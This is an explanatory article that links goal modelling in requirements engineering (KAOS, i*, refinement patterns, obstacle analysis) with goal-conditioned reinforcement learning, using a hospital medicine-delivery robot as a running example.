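# Defining and Achieving Goals in AI: Goal Modelling and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning

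## What counts as a goal, and who studies it

In the study of artificial systems, a goal is a condition that a system should bring about or keep true. A thermostat's goal might be a room at 20 degrees, and a delivery robot's might be a parcel on the right doorstep. Anyone who builds such a system has to state the goal precisely enough for someone to check it, then get the system to reach it. Two research traditions have developed around these tasks, mostly separately.

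Goal modelling comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering in which people work out what a system is for before building it. Practitioners write down what people want, break it into subgoals, and decide which person, device or program should be responsible for each. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning (GCRL), which comes from machine learning, researchers train one program that takes a goal as an input and learns by trial and error to reach it.

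Requirements engineers use "goal" to mean a sentence about how a whole system, including its people, should behave. Reinforcement learning researchers usually mean a piece of data, such as a set of coordinates, that goes into a neural network along with the robot's camera image or joint angles.

### Where the two traditions come from

Engineers discussed the purposes of systems long before they modelled those purposes. Ross and Schoman argued in 1977 that a definition of requirements has to explain why a system is needed, and several methods of that period began with an informal study of an organisation's problems. According to van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), researchers began to model goals in their own right in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Two methods from those years still dominate goal-oriented requirements engineering. KAOS can define goals in temporal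 logic, and i* focuses on actors and how they depend on one another. The graphs that the field uses to link a goal to its subgoals come from artificial intelligence. They are the AND/OR graphs of "problem reduction", a problem-solving technique that Nilsson described in 1971.

Goals in this tradition range from strategic to technical. For a railway, van Lamsweerde gives the examples of "serve more passengers" and the timely delivery of an acceleration command. The system includes people and devices as well as software, so safe transport depends on the passengers as well as the on-board controllers, the tracking system and the station computers. A goal becomes a requirement when a single piece of the new software can take sole responsibility for it. If the responsibility falls to a single person or device outside the software, the goal becomes an assumption, which the software cannot enforce.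 A list of requirements is complete if the requirements, together with known facts about the setting, are enough to prove that every goal will be met. A requirement that does not contribute to any such proof does not belong on the list.

Planning and agent programming are closely related fields. A classical planner receives a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves it. In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988), Leslie Kaelbling judged this approach unsuitable for a world that changes while the agent acts, and proposed a formalism called Gapps instead. The programmer writes symbolic rules that reduce goals to simpler ones, and a compiler turns the rules into a parallel program fast enough to respond in real time. Designers of agent programming languages introduced so many kinds of goal that van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff reviewed the common ones in *Goals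 in Agent Systems* (2008). They proposed a single definition to cover them and a general account of how an agent adopts, pursues and drops a goal.

Five years after her work on Gapps, Kaelbling started the other tradition with *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), which considered a learner whose goal keeps changing. Existing methods such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, could already handle the problem, but they did not exploit the fact that experience gathered on the way to one place is also informative about how to reach others. Her DG-learning algorithm did, and it outperformed Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment with random outcomes. The motive was partly architectural, since a learning module within a larger agent will receive its goals from the rest of the agent while it runs. The 1996 survey of reinforcement learning by Kaelbling,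 Littman and Moore makes this point under the heading *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces goal-conditioned reinforcement learning through a 2011 system called Horde to a 2015 design by Schaul and colleagues. Horde learned a separate estimate of future reward for each goal from shared experience. The 2015 design replaced those estimates with one neural network that takes the goal as an input. The paper credits much of the recent interest to hindsight relabelling, which reuses a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal it reached.

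### A robot in a corridor

A small example illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A hospital robot moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 3 and must bring medicine from cell 1 to the ward in cell 5. It picks up the medicine automatically when it enters cell 1. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) defines an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, r, \gamma, \rho_0 \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state here is the robot's cell and whether it is carrying the medicine. $A$ is the set of actions, left and right. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and in the corridor every move has one certain result.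 The reward function $r$ assigns a number to each step, which is 1 for the step that completes the delivery and ends the attempt, and 0 for every other step. $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action are assumed to be enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. The state therefore has to include the load, because the cell alone would not distinguish a robot in cell 3 on its way to the medicine from one on its way to the ward.

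The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor it is 0.9. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and the return of an attempt is the discounted sum of its rewards. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The shortest delivery takes six moves, two to the left and four to the right. Since counting starts at $t = 0$, the reward arrives at $t = 5$ and the return is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A robot that first steps right by mistake needs eight moves and gets $0.9^7$, about 0.48. A value function gives the expected return from each state onward under a given policy. Under the best policy, the value is 0.59 at the starting state, $0.9^3$ (about 0.73) just after the pick-up, and 1 in cell 4 with the medicine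 aboard.

A reward like this one, which is zero almost everywhere, is called sparse. It is easy to write and hard to misread, but the agent learns nothing from it until it succeeds by accident. A robot that chose its direction by tossing a coin would deliver the medicine within six moves once in 64 attempts, and would need 34 moves on average. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would need 9,900 moves on average just to cross from one end to the other. Liu and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, rewarding the agent at every step according to how close it is to the goal, can trap an agent that must first move away from its target. In the original corridor, for example, a robot whose only reward is minus its distance from cell 5 does best by driving straight to the ward and waiting there without the medicine.

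So far the robot has one goal. Suppose now that the medicine is already aboard and the destination changes from day to day. GCRL handles this by adding three items to the MDP: a goal space $G$, which is the set of goals the policy can receive; a distribution $p_g$ from which goals come; and a map $\varphi$ from each state to the goal that the state achieves. The reward and the policy both take the goal as an extra argument, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

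$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_g,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, g)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, g)\right]$$

and the value function takes two arguments as well. For a loaded robot in cell 3, the value is 1 if the destination is cell 4 and 0.9 if it is cell 5. One policy covers all the destinations, moving left for some and right for others.

### Three definitions

The requirements tradition defines a goal as a statement. *Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2008) calls it "a prescriptive statement of intent" that the system should satisfy through the cooperation of its agents, which can be people, devices or programs. People can negotiate, weaken, split up or assign to somebody else a prescriptive statement such as "the medicine should reach the ward", whereas negotiation cannot change a descriptive statement such as "the corridor has five cells".

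A goal that is either met or not implicitly defines a set of admissible behaviours, which are all the courses of events that comply with it. An Achieve goal admits those in which a target condition eventually holds, a Maintain goal those in which a good condition keeps holding, and an Avoid goal those in which a bad condition never occurs. Softgoals, such as speed or comfort, have no sharp line between met and unmet, and engineers use them to rank alternatives. This division differs from the familiar one between functions and qualities. For example, confidentiality is traditionally a quality of a system, but the goal "never disclose the patient's record" is either met or not.

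In most GCRL work a goal is a region of states. The goal $g$ is a point in the goal space, and the agent has reached it when its state maps to somewhere close enough:

$$\|\varphi(s) - g\| \le \varepsilon$$

For a robot arm that pushes a block, $\varphi$ might return the block's coordinates and ignore everything else about the scene, with $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The information $\varphi$ discards can change which policy is best. If $\varphi$ keeps only the cell number in the corridor, a robot in cell 5 has achieved the goal "5" whether or not it is loaded, and the best policy skips the medicine, arrives in two moves and collects 0.9. If $\varphi$ also keeps the load, the goal becomes "cell 5, carrying", and arriving without the medicine no longer achieves it.

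A region also describes a single moment. Requirements engineers routinely write Maintain goals such as "Keep the medicine below 8 degrees on the way", but a final position and load cannot express this goal, because two deliveries can end in the same state even if the medicine got warm during one of them. The state would also have to include the temperature record.

Colas and colleagues derive a broader definition from psychology, where Elliot and Fryer had described a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. For reinforcement learning, they define a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. $z_g$ is a compact encoding of the goal, which the policy receives as input, and $R_g$ is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved the goal. For the hospital robot, $z_g$ could be the pair (5, carrying), and $R_g$ could return 1 when the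 state matches that pair and 0 otherwise.

A region of states is then one of several kinds of goal. The encoding can also be a label that selects one of $N$ separate objectives, or a sentence such as "grow any blue object", with a classifier as $R_g$ that checks whether the state satisfies it. It can also be a list of weights that balances several objectives, in which case no state completes the goal and the agent tries to increase its score. This last kind is the closest thing in GCRL to a softgoal.

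The pair is therefore the closer of the two machine learning definitions to the engineer's statement. If $R_g$ can depend on a whole course of events, it can return 1 for every admissible behaviour and 0 for the rest. One remaining difference is that a behavioural goal treats all admissible behaviours alike, so a delivery in 600 moves satisfies "the medicine reaches the ward" as well as a delivery in six. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.59 for the six-move delivery and practically nothing for the 600-move one. The discount factor adds a preference for speed that nobody wrote into the goal, and a requirements engineer would want that preference on the diagram as a separate softgoal.

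The other difference is whether people's goals are represented. In the corridor, somebody has to put the medicine in cell 1. A goal model would record this as a goal for the pharmacist, on which the robot's success depends. The MDP leaves out the pharmacist, and its transition function specifies only that the robot finds medicine in cell 1.

The two fields also use the term "behavioural goal" differently. Van Lamsweerde uses it for a clear-cut goal about behaviour, as opposed to a softgoal. Liu and colleagues use it for the goal that an agent pursues during a particular attempt, which may be an intermediate goal. They distinguish it from the "desired goal", which the task sets, and the "achieved goal", which the current state satisfies.

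### How the surveys divide the field

The broadest count of goal-modelling research is *Goal-oriented requirements engineering*, a 2017 mapping study by Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues. In December 2015 they searched the Scopus database and found 966 publications, of which 394 had no citations. They examined the 350 with at least three citations and kept 246, which they sorted by type of contribution, form of evaluation, topic and modelling framework. About 91% of these papers propose something new, 53% contain a case study, and 7% report a controlled experiment. No framework dominates. i* accounts for 13.4% of the papers and KAOS for 12.6%, while 21.5% use goal models in general rather than a specific framework. Another 52 frameworks appear in one paper each. KAOS and i* researchers cite one another but seldom write papers together.

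The figures for frameworks are more reliable than those for topics, because it is fairly easy to tell which framework a paper uses. The coders tagged half of the papers as being about agents, but in their last consistency test, agreement on that tag was only 0.44 on a scale that corrects for chance, below their target of at least 0.67. Horkoff and colleagues left out workshop papers, and their citation threshold favours older work. Their search required the word "requirements" alongside a phrase such as "goal model". It missed Yu's 1997 paper on i*, which later won an award as the most influential of its conference, because the terminology had not yet settled when he wrote it. The search would also miss papers that model goals for a learning agent without mentioning requirements.

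Liu and colleagues classify goal-conditioned reinforcement learning algorithms by the form of the goal and by the phase of training in which the algorithm intervenes. The goal can be a feature vector, an image, a sentence, or something less common, such as a target score. The algorithm can intervene in choosing a goal to attempt, relabelling past experience, or optimising the policy. Their summary table classifies 29 algorithms, all of which use vector or image goals. Liu and colleagues refer readers to a separate survey for language goals. Goals that extend over time, which are routine in KAOS, appear only in a closing list of future directions.

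The survey by Colas and colleagues is narrower, covering only "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals. They organise the literature by three questions: what kinds of goal representation exist, how an agent can learn them, and how it should choose which goal to practise next. They leave out methods for learning the policy itself because they consider these largely independent of where the goals come from, so the two surveys complement each other better than their titles suggest. They also leave out multi-task learning, which they distinguish from learning multiple goals. A task is a whole MDP, so two tasks may differ in any component, including the layout of the corridor, while two goals in the same environment differ only in their reward functions.

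The more recent *Enhancing Autonomy and Efficiency in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2025) splits the work into defining the goal space, selecting a goal, learning to reach it, and "post-exploring", in which the agent keeps exploring after reaching the goal. Neither survey uses post-exploring as a heading.

Work that surveys both traditions together is harder to find. Jonathan Leung's doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University, *Towards human-level artificial intelligence agents* (2024), reviews methods for defining and achieving goals in goal modelling and reinforcement learning, and identifies how the two areas are related. It then builds on Goal Net, a graphical method that lets designers lay out an agent's goals even if they don't program. An earlier paper by Leung, Shen and colleagues, *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), gives the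 reason for joining the two areas. A designer often knows which subgoals lead to a goal, and a learner with this knowledge should need less practice and be less likely to pursue something the designer did not want. Many goal models show only how a goal breaks down into parts, but a Goal Net also records which goal follows which. For the hospital robot, it would run from the start to "medicine collected" and then to "medicine delivered". One learned policy chooses the next goal from those the diagram allows, and a second, goal-conditioned policy chooses the moves.

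## Stating a goal and refining it into subgoals

Before a designer can give subgoals to a learning agent, someone has to find them and check that achieving them would achieve the goal. Requirements engineers have a procedure for this, and KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is one of its most explicit versions. The analyst collects some initial goals, asks why people want them and how the system could achieve them, sorts them by type, and keeps splitting them until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one.

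### Asking why and how

The first goals usually come from documents and interviews. Analysts look for phrases such as "in order to" and "purpose", and they list problems with the present system, because the opposite of each problem is a candidate goal. Van Lamsweerde began this way with a description of a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. On first reading, he found softgoals such as serving more passengers and some precise rules, including one that forbade trains to enter a closed gate. He asked why the gate was there and found that its purpose is to keep trains off a track switch that is in the wrong position. Once he had written down this parent goal, he saw that it needed a second rule, which is to keep the gate closed whenever the switch is in the wrong position.

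Asking how a goal can be achieved leads down the graph to its subgoals. Van Lamsweerde gave two answers to the question of how trains could keep a safe stopping distance. A central system could work out safe commands for every train, or each train could receive the speed and position of the train ahead and work out its own acceleration. He treated these as alternatives because they describe different systems, which makes this an OR-refinement. Analysts move up and down the graph throughout a project, and he calls the idea that the method is top-down a common misunderstanding.

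Asking why a goal matters leads to a higher-level goal, but the questions have to stop somewhere. The ward wants its medicine so that patients get their doses on time, and patients need their doses so that they recover. Van Lamsweerde explains in *From Worlds to Machines* that the top of the graph should contain goals that the agents in the system can achieve among themselves. Recovery depends on much more than a robot, a pharmacist and a nurse, so it doesn't belong in the graph.

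People can agree on a goal's short name but disagree about what it means. For example, "Doors closed while moving" doesn't specify whether the doors may open when the train halts between stations. Each goal in KAOS therefore has a written definition, and van Lamsweerde wants everyone involved in the project to agree on it. He also recommends checking the converse of each Achieve goal. If a shop must send an item when the customer has paid, it probably should send the item *only* when the customer has paid, which is a separate Maintain goal. For the hospital robot, "ordered medicine reaches the ward" suggests a second goal that the hospital would surely also want, "only ordered medicine reaches the ward".

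### Writing the goal as a formula

The type of a goal (Achieve, Maintain, Avoid or softgoal) determines what kind of formula it can have. The robot's delivery goal is an Achieve goal:

$$\forall m : \mathit{Medicine}\quad \mathit{Ordered}(m) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathit{InWard}(m)$$

The opening $\forall m : \mathit{Medicine}$ means "for every item $m$ of medicine". $\mathit{Ordered}(m)$ is true whenever the ward has an open order for that item, and $\mathit{InWard}(m)$ is true whenever the item is in the ward. The diamond $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". $P \Rightarrow Q$ abbreviates $\Box(P \rightarrow Q)$, where $\rightarrow$ is the ordinary "if ... then" for a single moment and the box $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on". Without the box, the formula would cover only the orders that are open at the start. The whole formula means that whenever the ward has an open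 order for an item, that item is in the ward then or later.

A Maintain goal has the simpler form $P \Rightarrow Q$, and an Avoid goal has the form $P \Rightarrow \neg Q$, where $\neg$ means "not". A softgoal has no such formula. The delivery formula sets no deadline, but KAOS logic allows time limits, so an analyst could write $\Diamond_{\le 30\,\mathrm{min}}$ to require delivery within 30 minutes. These formulas are optional, and according to van Lamsweerde, analysts write them only for the critical parts of a system.

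### When subgoals add up to the goal

An AND-refinement in KAOS should meet three conditions. Let $G$ be the parent goal, $G_1, \dots, G_n$ its subgoals, and $\mathit{Dom}$ the known facts about the setting, such as the fact that the robot picks up medicine when it enters cell 1. The subgoals must be sufficient:

$$\{G_1, \dots, G_n, \mathit{Dom}\} \models G$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails", so $G$ must hold in every course of events in which everything on the left holds. No subgoal may be redundant, which means that the entailment must fail if the analyst removes any one of them:

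$$\{G_j : j \neq i\} \cup \mathit{Dom} \not\models G \quad \text{for each } i$$

Finally, the subgoals and the facts must be consistent, so that at least one course of events satisfies them all:

$$\{G_1, \dots, G_n, \mathit{Dom}\} \not\models \mathit{false}$$

Without the consistency condition, contradictory subgoals would pass the test for sufficiency. For example, "the robot never enters cell 1" and "the robot fetches the medicine from cell 1" cannot both hold, so there is no case in which both hold and the delivery fails. The two subgoals therefore trivially entail delivery.

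Proving an entailment in temporal logic takes skill that most analysts do not have. *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996) offers a library of standard refinements that logicians need to prove correct only once. The analyst finds a pattern that fits and fills in its placeholders.

In the milestone pattern, the analyst names an intermediate condition $R$ on the way from $P$ to $Q$:

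$$P \Rightarrow \Diamond Q \quad\text{becomes}\quad P \Rightarrow \Diamond R \;\text{ and }\; R \Rightarrow \Diamond Q$$

For the robot, $P$ is "ordered", $R$ is "loaded" and $Q$ is "in the ward". If every order leads to a loaded robot, and every loaded robot reaches the ward, then every order leads to a robot reaching the ward. Both subgoals are necessary, since a robot that satisfied only the first could load the medicine and stay in cell 1.

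Another pattern is useful when progress has to wait for something, such as a green signal. It has three subgoals:

$$P \wedge R \Rightarrow \Diamond Q, \qquad P \Rightarrow \Diamond R, \qquad P \Rightarrow P\,\mathsf{W}\,Q$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", and $P\,\mathsf{W}\,Q$ means that $P$ continues to hold unless $Q$ becomes true. Van Lamsweerde applied the pattern to a train that must move from one block of track to the next. Two obvious subgoals are that the train moves on when the signal is at "go" and that the signal eventually changes to "go". Matching these against the pattern shows that a third subgoal is missing, namely that the train waits in its block until it can move on. A later tool finds the same gap without a pattern by searching for a short sequence of events in which the subgoals hold but the parent goal fails. In van Lamsweerde's example, the tool found a sequence in which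 the train rolls back into the previous block, so it is no longer in its own block when the signal changes.

Van Lamsweerde called this pattern "decomposition by case" in 2001 and "guard introduction" by 2008. The newer name is better because another of the patterns is a plain split into cases. For example, a library that wants to satisfy every request for a book can split that goal into "the reader borrows a copy if one is available" and "a copy becomes available within 15 days if none is". This split is an AND-refinement because the same library has to handle both cases. Van Lamsweerde warns analysts not to confuse it with an OR-refinement, where each option describes a different library, such as one that lends paper books or one that lends electronic books.

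### Handing each subgoal to one agent

Refinement ends when each remaining goal can be achieved by a single agent. Van Lamsweerde's rough test is that the agent must be able to monitor what it needs to know to act on the goal, and control what the goal constrains. A train's door controller, for example, cannot observe movement directly and has only a speed measurement. The goal "doors closed while the train is moving" therefore becomes "doors closed while the measured speed is not zero", together with the assumption that the train is moving exactly when the measured speed is not zero. If the speedometer is faulty, the controller can achieve its goal while the train runs with its doors open.

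Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave drew the same boundary between a "machine" (the computer and its software) and its environment. A requirement is a wish about the environment. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), they count a requirement as a specification, which a programmer can start from, only if it meets three conditions. It must mention only events that the machine takes part in, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

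Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of coins paid. The machine detects each coin and each push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries or make anyone insert a coin. The zoo's goal must therefore be refined into a specification that uses only events the machine can detect or control. Each entry follows a separate push, and nobody can push a locked barrier, so the machine can meet the goal by counting coins and pushes and locking the barrier before pushes can outnumber coins.

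The general rule is

$$K, S \models R$$

where $R$ is the requirements, $S$ the specification and $K$ the domain knowledge. In the definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, domain knowledge describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the rule as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. For Zave, the framework makes it possible to tell exactly when requirements engineering is complete. The formula has the same shape as the KAOS condition for a sufficient refinement, although the vocabularies clash: a "requirement" in KAOS is close to what Jackson and Zave call a specification.

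A proof of this kind depends on $K$ being true. For example, the driver of a car with an automatic handbrake wants the brake to release when she sets out. Software cannot observe her intention, so the designers make the brake release when the engine speed rises. This works if engine speed rises only when the driver wants to leave. But it also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that met its specification perfectly could release the brake of a parked car. Van Lamsweerde uses the air conditioner's effect on engine speed to argue that the analysis has to cover air conditioning, even though it seems unrelated.

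### The hospital robot in KAOS

The corridor from the previous section also has a shelf in cell 1 that sends the robot a signal when medicine is on it, a door between cells 4 and 5 that a nurse opens, and people walking about.

The parent goal is the delivery formula above. The analyst can apply the milestone pattern repeatedly to insert three conditions between "ordered" and "in the ward": the medicine is on the shelf, then aboard the robot, then at the ward door. The guard pattern fits the final step into the ward because the robot has to wait for the door to open. This pattern gives three subgoals: the robot goes in when the door is open, the door eventually opens, and the robot stays at the door until it can go in. The third subgoal is as easy to overlook as the waiting train. Without it, the robot could leave to recharge after a minute at the door and miss the nurse every time.

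Keeping a distance from people starts as the Maintain goal "the robot is always at least one metre from any person". This goal fails the control test because anyone can walk up to the robot. The hospital could expect people to stay away, but depending on that would be unwise, so it can instead weaken the goal to "the robot stands still whenever a person is within one metre". Jackson and Zave weakened a goal in a similar way in their zoo example. No machine could guarantee entry to everyone who had paid, since a police cordon might be in the way, so they required only that the machine itself not keep paying visitors out.

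Even the weaker goal refers to the person's real distance, but the robot has only a sensor reading. It also needs room to brake, so its own goal is to brake whenever the reading is below 1.5 metres. This achieves the parent goal, assuming that the sensor is accurate and that a robot that starts to brake at 1.5 metres stops before the person is within one metre. The braking assumption is plausible for a person who is walking but doubtful for a running child.

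| Leaf goal | Meaning | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve[MedicineOnShelf] | After an order, the medicine is eventually on the shelf | Pharmacist |
| Achieve[MedicineLoaded] | After the shelf signal, the medicine is eventually aboard | Robot |
| Achieve[LoadedRobotAtDoor] | After loading, the robot eventually reaches the door with the medicine | Robot |
| Achieve[DoorOpen] | While the loaded robot is at the door, the door eventually opens | Nurse |
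| Achieve[InWardWhenDoorOpen] | If the loaded robot is at the door and the door is open, the medicine is eventually in the ward | Robot |
| Maintain[WaitingAtDoor] | The loaded robot stays at the door unless the medicine enters the ward | Robot |
| Maintain[BrakingNearPeople] | The robot brakes whenever the distance reading is below 1.5 metres | Robot |

The robot's five goals are requirements, and the pharmacist's and the nurse's goals are assumptions. The refinement also depends on the assumption that the shelf signal is on exactly when medicine is on the shelf.

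Speed appears as the softgoal Minimise[DeliveryTime], which the hospital can use to compare designs. Suppose a porter could carry the medicine to the robot in cell 3. The robot's trip would shrink from six moves to two, but the porter would lose time the hospital may want for other work. An analyst would draw the two options, with and without the porter, as an OR-refinement and mark each as good or bad for delivery time and for a second softgoal, staff time.

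The last step in KAOS is to turn leaf goals into conditions on operations. The robot's Move operation takes it from one cell to the next. Maintain[BrakingNearPeople] adds the precondition that the distance reading is at least 1.5 metres. The model links this condition to the goal, so a programmer can later trace why the check is there. The model still relies on the assumption that people eventually get out of the way. If somebody stands in the doorway all afternoon, the robot can't meet both the delivery goal and the distance goal. Finding such conflicts is a separate stage of the analysis.

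### Actors who depend on one another

The table lists the pharmacist only as a name beside a goal. A modeller using Eric Yu's i* language, from the mid-1990s, starts with people like the pharmacist and asks what they want. Researchers extended the language in so many directions that newcomers found it hard to learn, and in 2016 the i* community agreed on a common core. *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) defines that core.

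An actor in iStar 2.0 can be a role, such as "pharmacist", or an agent with a physical existence, such as a particular person, hospital or robot. Each actor has a boundary that encloses what the actor wants. A goal is a state of affairs with clear criteria for success, a task is a set of actions, and a resource is a physical object or a piece of information. A quality is an attribute, such as speed, that the actor wants at some level. Qualities replace softgoals, but the desired level may be exact, so "delivery within 20 minutes" also counts as a quality.

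Goals and tasks have AND- and OR-refinements, much as in KAOS, although the links are less formal. Four kinds of contribution link record how an element affects a quality. "Make" means sufficient evidence that the quality is satisfied, and "help" means weak evidence that it is. "Hurt" means weak evidence against the quality being satisfied, and "break" means sufficient evidence against it.

One actor can depend on another for a goal, a quality, a task or a resource, and the type of dependency determines how much freedom the other actor has. If a ward depends on the robot for the goal "medicine delivered", the robot may take any route, but if the ward depends on it for the task "drive along the corridor to cell 5", the robot has to follow that procedure.

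An i* sketch of the hospital has the nurse, the robot and the pharmacist as actors. The nurse depends on the robot for the goal "medicine delivered" and on the pharmacist for the quality "prompt preparation". The robot depends on the nurse for the task "open the door" and on the pharmacist for a resource, the medicine. People in the corridor depend on the robot for the quality "safe distance".

Inside the pharmacist's boundary, the goal "orders prepared" has an OR-refinement into two tasks: preparing each order immediately, or preparing orders in batches every two hours. Immediate preparation helps the quality "prompt preparation" but hurts "few interruptions", which the pharmacist also cares about. Batching has the opposite effects, so the pharmacist has a reason to choose it even though it makes deliveries late.

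The KAOS tree does not show this, because both ways of working satisfy Achieve[MedicineOnShelf] and the tree does not record what the pharmacist would prefer. An actor-centred model is most useful when a goal depends on somebody with other things to do. Analysts using KAOS can record agents' wishes and dependencies in a separate agent model, whereas analysts using i* start with them.

The i* sketch doesn't require the robot to load the medicine before it drives to the ward, whereas in KAOS the milestones fix the order. Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos, in *Towards an iStar 2.0 Extension for Analyzing Goal Variability*, point out that standard i* leaves out the order of tasks and their different possible outcomes. In their example of a merchant and a customer, the merchant could ship the product before or after payment, and an express shipment might get lost. Their extension adds links showing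 that one task must come before another, and sets of possible outcomes with probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the customer finds a quote acceptable. Researchers can translate such models into planning problems, and have also used them to build simulators for reinforcement learning.

Tropos and the Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL) belong to the same family as i*. Tropos extends the use of i* concepts to the later stages of software development, notably the design of systems built from software agents. GRL is closely related to i*, and the International Telecommunication Union adopted it as part of a standard notation for requirements.

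### Use in practice

The most detailed evidence from industry comes from the developers of KAOS. They had used it in 11 industrial projects by 2001 and about 25 by 2008, for systems ranging from air traffic control to a newspaper's back office. Van Lamsweerde reports the sizes of seven models, which contained 56 to 640 goals. A medium-sized project took one or two consultants two to five months, for a total of three to eight person-months. Building and checking the model took about twice as much effort as interviewing the people involved.

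In most of the projects, he writes, customers felt that the method produced much better requirements documents. Managers had little interest in the other diagrams but used the goal graphs to compare options. The refinement patterns worked "surprisingly well" for analysts who knew no temporal logic, and revealed questionable refinements in several models. This suggests that much of the benefit does not depend on formal proof. But these observations come from the people who created the method, and his report does not compare the projects with similar ones that did not use goal models. The tools for formal analysis were still research prototypes in 2008, so the projects are weak evidence for the fully formal version of KAOS.

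Outside these projects, uptake is in doubt. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, examined the gap between research and industrial practice. According to Chuniversiteit's blog summary of the paper, practitioners are not yet entirely convinced. Engelsman and Wieringa, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering and Enterprise Architecture*, describe a related gap inside companies, where every part of the IT architecture should ideally trace back to a business goal but in practice does not. They drew on KAOS, i*, Tropos and two business frameworks to improve this traceability, and report two case studies.

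Researchers have responded to these doubts in different ways, and the i* community accepted some of the blame. Dalpiaz and colleagues write that the most critical drawback of i*'s many variants is the difficulty of spreading i* beyond experts, which they say affects students, teachers, practitioners and toolmakers. A smaller, common language is a sensible remedy, but the guide that introduced it only calls for studies of whether people find it easy to use.

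Van Lamsweerde also considers bringing goal modelling into normal practice the biggest challenge, but he holds practitioners more responsible. He compares them to smokers who know smoking is unhealthy but continue. The comparison assumes that the benefits of goal modelling are as well established as the harms of smoking. The literature contains few controlled experiments, so a company that hesitates to spend several person-months on a goal model may be waiting for better evidence.

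## Checking a goal model for obstacles, conflicts and better alternatives

The hospital robot's goal model guarantees delivery only if every agent does its part and every assumption holds. In a real hospital, someone might leave a bed in the corridor, the battery might run down, or the pharmacist might mix up two orders. Before anyone builds the robot, analysts therefore search the model for ways its goals can fail or conflict, and compare alternative designs.

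### Finding obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, call a condition $O$ an obstacle to a goal $G$ if

$$\{O, \mathit{Dom}\} \models \neg G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{O, \mathit{Dom}\} \not\models \mathit{false}$$

An obstacle to a goal is a condition that, together with the known facts about the setting, entails that the goal fails. Those facts must also not rule the obstacle out. The recommended approach is to start from the leaf goals, because an obstacle to a broad goal is usually too vague to act on.

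Take the leaf goal that a loaded robot reaches the ward door, with a limit of ten minutes added:

$$\mathit{Loaded} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}\, \mathit{AtDoor}$$

The analyst begins by negating it:

$$\Diamond(\mathit{Loaded} \wedge \Box_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}\, \neg\mathit{AtDoor})$$

This formula means that at some moment the robot is loaded and then spends the next ten minutes somewhere other than the door. It describes every possible failure and explains none of them, so the analyst looks for facts that must hold whenever a robot is at the door. One such fact is that the robot is not stuck in the corridor, or $\mathit{AtDoor} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{Stuck}$. It follows that a stuck robot is not at the door, so the analyst can put $\mathit{Stuck}$ in place of $\neg\mathit{AtDoor}$:

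$$\Diamond(\mathit{Loaded} \wedge \Box_{\le 10\,\mathrm{min}}\, \mathit{Stuck})$$

An analyst can investigate this obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call the substitution "regression", and the analyst can repeat it to find what would keep the robot stuck, such as a bed in cell 4. Other necessary conditions, such as a charged battery, lead to other obstacles. The analyst can start with a short list of known facts and add to it by asking the hospital's staff what a robot needs to arrive.

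A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must succeed whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give an example that Jackson took from a real aircraft incident. The braking software assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. This assumption fails if the wheels are not out, if something blocks them, or if the plane is aquaplaning. The list is complete only if a moving plane's wheels always turn when none of these happens, and an analyst who doesn't know whether this is true can't claim completeness. The robot's list is incomplete, because a robot that is stuck for eight minutes and then drives for three is late even though it was never stuck for the full ten.

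As with refinement, analysts can avoid most of the logic by using a library of proven patterns. One pattern covers starvation, in which a request waits forever because others keep getting ahead of it. An order for a routine medicine could starve if urgent orders always reach the pharmacist first. Analysts can also use informal checklists. If an agent depends on information, for example, they consider whether it could be missing, late, out of date or about the wrong thing. The shelf signal might be on because another patient's medicine is there. Checklists take less work than regression but do not guarantee that the resulting list of obstacles is correct or complete.

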